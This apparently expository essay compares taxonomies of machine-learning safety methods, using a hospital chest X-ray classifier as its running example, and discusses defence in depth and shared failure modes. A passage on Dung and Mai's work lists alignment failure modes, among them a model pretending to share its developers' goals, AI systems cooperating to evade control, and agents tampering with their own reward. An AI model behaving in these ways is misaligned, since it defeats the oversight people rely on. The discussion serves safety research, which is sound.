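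Most schemes classify activation monitors the same way, but Houben and colleagues cover related methods in several places. Under dataset optimisation, they discuss outlier detection in general. Under uncertainty, they discuss the use of a network's internal features to detect errors, and under verification, they discuss programs that watch a network's inputs and outputs. An input that an outlier detector rejects may reveal a gap in the dataset, which the developer can then fill. This may explain the placement under dataset optimisation, which otherwise seems odd for a method that checks one image at a time.

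How a scheme classifies data augmentation depends on whether it sorts methods by means or by purpose, and augmentation has more than one purpose. Houben and colleagues note that developers can use rotated or shifted images to test a network as well as to train it, and augmentation used for testing belongs under verification. They list adversarial training both as a defence against attacks and as a form of augmentation.

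The disagreement about saliency maps is more serious. Mohseni and colleagues classify explanations of single decisions, including these maps, as inherently safe design, together with models that people can read directly. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that explaining an unreadable model afterwards does not make it inherently safe. Their position is more convincing, because a map drawn after the decision removes no hazard from the network. Mohseni and colleagues also observe that designers mostly use such techniques to improve networks and training, not to support a safety assessment. A concept bottleneck fits inherently safe design better, although only its last step is readable.

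Verification is in the robustness group of the 2022 survey because engineers most often verify robustness to small changes. Mohseni and colleagues put it under safe design because a proof can show that a network is free of a specified error before anyone uses it. However, a verifier does not change the network, so if the proof fails, the developer still has to find another way to make the network safe.

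### Where data and design fixes end

The third group is the hardest to separate from the classical fixes to data and design. Of the robustness methods that Könighofer and colleagues list, data augmentation and removing non-robust features change the training set, as do generative models when developers use them to make extra images. Regularisation usually adds a term to the loss, and its strength is one of the settings that the survey calls classical. Transfer learning changes where training starts, and only verification leaves the training process unchanged.

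The other two groups have fewer such cases. An ensemble repeats ordinary training with different starting parameters, and an activation monitor observes a finished network. The built-in confidence output is an exception, because it changes the architecture.

A method from one group can also produce a data fix. In active learning, developers have many unlabelled images and can pay for only some of the labels. Houben and colleagues describe a version that works as follows:

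1. Developers train a network on the images that already have labels.
2. They use Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the network's uncertainty about each unlabelled image.
3. A person labels the images with the highest uncertainty.
4. Developers add these to the training set, train further and repeat the process.

The uncertainty estimate belongs to the survey's first group, but here it improves the training set. The hospital could instead use the same estimate to send doubtful cases to a radiologist, which would leave the training set unchanged but, unlike the first use, would protect a patient whose X-ray arrives today.

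Mohseni and colleagues avoid the boundary by putting data cleaning, augmentation, network size and regularisation under the single heading of performance and robustness. Their grouping is more consistent than the 2022 survey's, but it hides a practical difference, because a hospital that buys a network can clean its own labels but must rely on the developer to change the network.

Classifying each method by both its target and its purpose removes much of the confusion. Augmentation targets the data for robustness, and correcting wrong labels targets the data for accuracy. Active learning combines a measurement of the trained model with a change to the data. Listing target and purpose separately is less convenient than sorting methods into three groups, but it does not force a choice between two true descriptions.

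### System-level or unit-level

Könighofer and colleagues say their three groups of methods address safety from a system-level perspective, while Mohseni and colleagues call a very similar collection of methods unit-level.

Mohseni and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the processes that reduce the risk of harm when a component malfunctions. Industrial standards therefore require engineers to analyse hazards, test how the components work together and document the design. They use *dependability* to describe a single component, and a dependable model keeps its prediction errors low. Mohseni and colleagues state that their survey concerns the dependability of the algorithm, not the safety of a complex system that contains it.

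Könighofer and colleagues do not define "system-level". They may mean that their methods target the finished AI system, for instance by putting a detector in front of a network, while the classical methods target only the ingredients of training. If so, the word means different things in the two papers. But this reading does not fit data augmentation, which changes only an ingredient of training.

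Improving one component can make the whole system worse. Suppose the network processes 300 X-rays a day and gets 15 of them wrong. A new detector rejects 60 images, including 10 of the 15 errors, and sends them to a radiologist who has time for 40. The error rate among the accepted images falls from 5% to about 2%. But the queue grows by 20 images a day, and after a week 140 patients are waiting, perhaps including some who urgently need treatment. Whether the hospital is safer depends on its staffing and how it orders the queue, and the usual measures of a detector don't include either factor.

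The unit-level description is therefore more accurate for most methods, but less accurate for runtime error detection. Mohseni and colleagues expect a system that detects a possible error to start a fail-safe plan, which needs people or equipment outside the model. Runtime enforcement is closer to the system level, because its formal model includes the environment as well as the agent.

### What the three groups leave out

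A system can do well in all three groups but pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the hospital has no reliable record of who had pneumonia, so the developers use "received antibiotics" as the label. Some physicians prescribe antibiotics too often. The network could predict their prescriptions accurately, give calibrated probabilities, remain correct on images from a new scanner and highlight the part of the lung that worried the physicians. It would still flag patients who do not have pneumonia, because it learned to predict who receives antibiotics.

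None of the groups includes methods for choosing a goal, although an explanation might prompt someone to question the label. A shield would not help, since it enforces even a mistaken specification. Hendrycks and colleagues treat alignment as a separate problem, and Mohseni and colleagues have a category for design specification.

The groups also leave out misuse, in which a person uses a working system to cause harm. An insurer could use an accurate X-ray network to turn away people with early signs of disease. Better uncertainty estimates would help the insurer do so more reliably. Preventing this requires control over access or rules about permitted uses. For language models, developers can partly prevent misuse by filtering dangerous text from the training data, which would fall under the survey's classical approaches.

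Human oversight appears in the survey mainly as part of a technique, such as when a person helps an outlier detector or reads an explanation. Its groups don't cover whether that person has enough time and training, or the authority to stop the system. Varshney's procedural safeguards cover some of this. He suggests designing software that warns inexperienced users before they set up a model wrongly, and opening code and data to public audits.

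The three groups cover only a small part of the risk management described in taxonomies for organisations. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) builds on an MIT taxonomy that sorts 831 measures from 13 existing frameworks into four main categories: governance, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency. Most of the methods in the 2022 survey would fall under technical controls, with some under testing and monitoring. The other categories cover measures such as whistleblower protection, staged release and incident reporting.

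These omissions are acceptable in a rough sorting for a survey about runtime enforcement, but they would mislead a reader who took the three groups as a complete list of what a safe system needs.

### What researchers study and what companies do

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, counted what safety researchers work on. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed papers up to 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 candidates. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading and filtering, they kept 383 and sorted them by the risk each one addresses. From most to least frequent, the eight types are:

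1. Noise and outliers
2. Lack of monitoring
3. System misspecification, where developers misunderstand what the system should do
4. Lack of control enforcement, which includes goals that conflict with human preferences
5. Unsafe exploration, where an agent causes harm while learning
6. Adversarial attacks
7. Distributions that change over time
8. Undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that tampers with its own reward

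The survey's three groups mainly cover the first two types, attacks and changing distributions. Shields address unsafe exploration. Misspecification, control enforcement and undesirable behaviour mostly fall outside the groups. Two of these three are in the upper half of the list, so researchers had done substantial work on problems that the groups largely leave out.

The ranking depends on where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh drew the boundaries. They cite a well-known baseline for detecting OOD inputs as an example of work on noise and outliers, but they classify research on how systems behave on such inputs as work on changing distributions. Merging the two types would widen the lead of noise and outliers. The search also required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. This favours papers on robustness and would miss a paper on calibration that used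 none of these words. The largest group of methods in the 383 papers is algorithms tested in experiments. About a tenth of the papers present theoretical algorithms with proofs, often without an experiment.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. The ethics papers are the complete output of two conferences, while the safety papers come from the earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so the similar counts do not mean that the fields are equally large.

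Ethics researchers had long studied injustice and harms that people already suffer, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do. Both groups were concerned about transparency and weak governance. According to a language model's ratings, 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantially with the other field. A classification drawn from only one literature is therefore likely to miss problems long studied in the other.

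Popchanovska and colleagues counted responses to actual failures rather than counting research papers. They used a language model to search 9,705 media articles about AI incidents for actions people took in response. They found explicit actions in 6,893 articles and assigned 23,994 labels in total. About 40% of the labels, 9,629, did not fit the MIT taxonomy, so the researchers added categories for restricting or correcting a system, for legal enforcement, for financial measures, and for avoidance and denial.

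Two of these additions, legal penalties and denial, are very different from anything in the 2022 survey. A fine or a lawsuit can make a company change its system, but the engineers still have to work out what to change. Denial is not a safety measure. The count also depends on what journalists report, so it will rarely include a hospital that quietly retrains its network. It shows how organisations respond in public but does not measure which responses reduce harm.

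### Classifications as checklists

Mohseni and colleagues propose using their taxonomy as a checklist, so that designers can see how many different safety strategies a system includes. According to Houben and colleagues, most methods address only one weakness, so the argument that a complex system is safe will usually need several methods.

Developers can use a checklist to find out that a whole kind of protection is missing. For example, a developer who has spent a year on adversarial training may notice that nothing checks the images once the network is in use. But the gaps a developer finds depend on which checklist they pick.

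Suppose the hospital trains an ensemble, applies temperature scaling and augments its images with random changes in brightness. It then has a method from every group in the 2022 survey's classification. Mohseni and colleagues classify both the ensemble and temperature scaling as runtime error detection, so under their scheme the hospital has no method for inherently safe design. The hospital's methods cover three of the nine chapters in the survey by Houben and colleagues.

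Ticking every item on the first list would not stop the knee X-ray. The X-ray's score can stay high despite the ensemble and the temperature scaling, and training on brighter and darker chests does not teach the network to recognise a knee. A smaller set of methods chosen for known failures could protect the hospital better. One such method is a simple classifier trained to tell knees from chests, which would earn only one tick.

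A list of categories also does not show whether the methods interfere with one another. Mohseni and colleagues cite evidence that training methods that work best against one kind of distribution shift can reduce robustness to others. Houben and colleagues describe a similar problem with compression, which removes parameters or stores them less precisely so that a network can run on small devices. They cite a 2019 study in which naive compression made networks less robust to attacks. If a hospital tested a large network for robustness and then installed a compressed copy, it could wrongly list the copy as robust.

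### Independent layers and shared failures

Engineers combine imperfect protections on the principle of *defence in depth*, which means that the system stays safe if some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain why this depends on whether the protections fail together. If ten techniques each fail with a probability of 0.1, and the failures are independent, all ten fail with a probability of

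$$0.1^{10}=0.0000000001$$

If they always fail in the same situations, the probability stays at 0.1, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

Even a small common cause of failure can account for most of the errors that get past a set of checks. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of the network's errors. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of the errors get past all three. Now suppose that all three checks miss the same 2% of errors, and that their other misses are independent. Each check still misses 10% overall, but about 2.05% of the errors get past all three, about twenty times as many as before.

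Dung and Mai applied this idea to techniques for aligning highly capable AI systems. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, and they consider seven:

1. Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of the technique, including any loss of performance.
2. AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
3. Early in training, a model starts to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
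4. Several AI systems cooperate to evade control.
5. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
6. Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
7. A model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

The counts come from their summary table.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
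| AI feedback | Another model rates the outputs according to written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers change the internal directions linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
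| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker models, and training teaches a model to match the combined result | 2 |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current models, but they share five failure modes, so using all three adds less protection than three techniques with different failure modes would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because the only failure mode in the table that clearly applies to both is dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. The low counts of failure modes for the last two techniques are less certain, because in their discussion Dung and Mai also treat extreme capabilities as a failure mode of Scientist AI and suggest that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and cooperation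 between models.

This analysis has little direct bearing on the three groups. Dung and Mai left out methods for distribution shift, monitoring and safety evaluations, which excludes outlier detection and most work on robustness. Representation engineering is the only technique in the table that resembles the methods in this classification, since it uses a model's internal activations. The analysis is also theoretical. Two techniques that share a failure mode could both fail under the same condition, but they might still fail on different inputs. Dung and Mai call their conclusions exploratory and chose the failure modes themselves, so the counts are not estimates of risk.

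The hospital can still use their approach by listing its own failures and checking which methods address them. The next table has one method from each of the first two groups and two from the third, because that group combines robustness with interpretability.

| Method | Knee X-ray | Reliance on the portable mark | Brighter scanner | Faint patch that may be a scar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Misses it if the members agree | Misses it if all members learned it | May show some doubt | Shows doubt |
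| Activation monitor | Catches it if an activation leaves its usual range | Misses it, since the mark is common in training | May reject the images | Misses it |
| Brightness augmentation | No help | No help | Helps | No help |
| Saliency map | May look odd to a radiologist | May reveal it | Little help | Little help |

Choosing one method from each group gives the hospital wider coverage but little redundancy. In this example, only the saliency map is likely to expose the portable mark, so the other methods do not compensate if a radiologist ignores the map. Dung and Mai's multiplication of failure rates applies to protections that are each meant to be sufficient alone. An ensemble and a brightness augmentation address different problems, so multiplying their failure rates would be wrong.

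The methods also share causes of failure. All the networks in the ensemble learned from the same images. The activation monitor and the saliency map both depend on the trained network, so neither can use a feature that the network never learned. A separate classifier for body parts, trained on other images, would share fewer of these weaknesses, although the 2022 survey would group it with the activation monitor.

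Monitors can together miss many errors even when their misses are nearly independent. In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, the three monitors together caught errors on 9.7% of the images. They would have caught errors on about 10.2% if their misses had been independent, so they failed almost independently. They still missed about half of the errors, because each monitor alone missed nearly four fifths of them.

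A hospital can test for shared failures by running every check on the same set of known errors and counting the errors that all the checks miss. If there are 200 errors and three checks that each miss 10% independently, all three would miss the same error 0.2 times on average, so most such tests would find none. Finding four would be strong evidence of a common cause, and those four images would be the best place to start looking for it.
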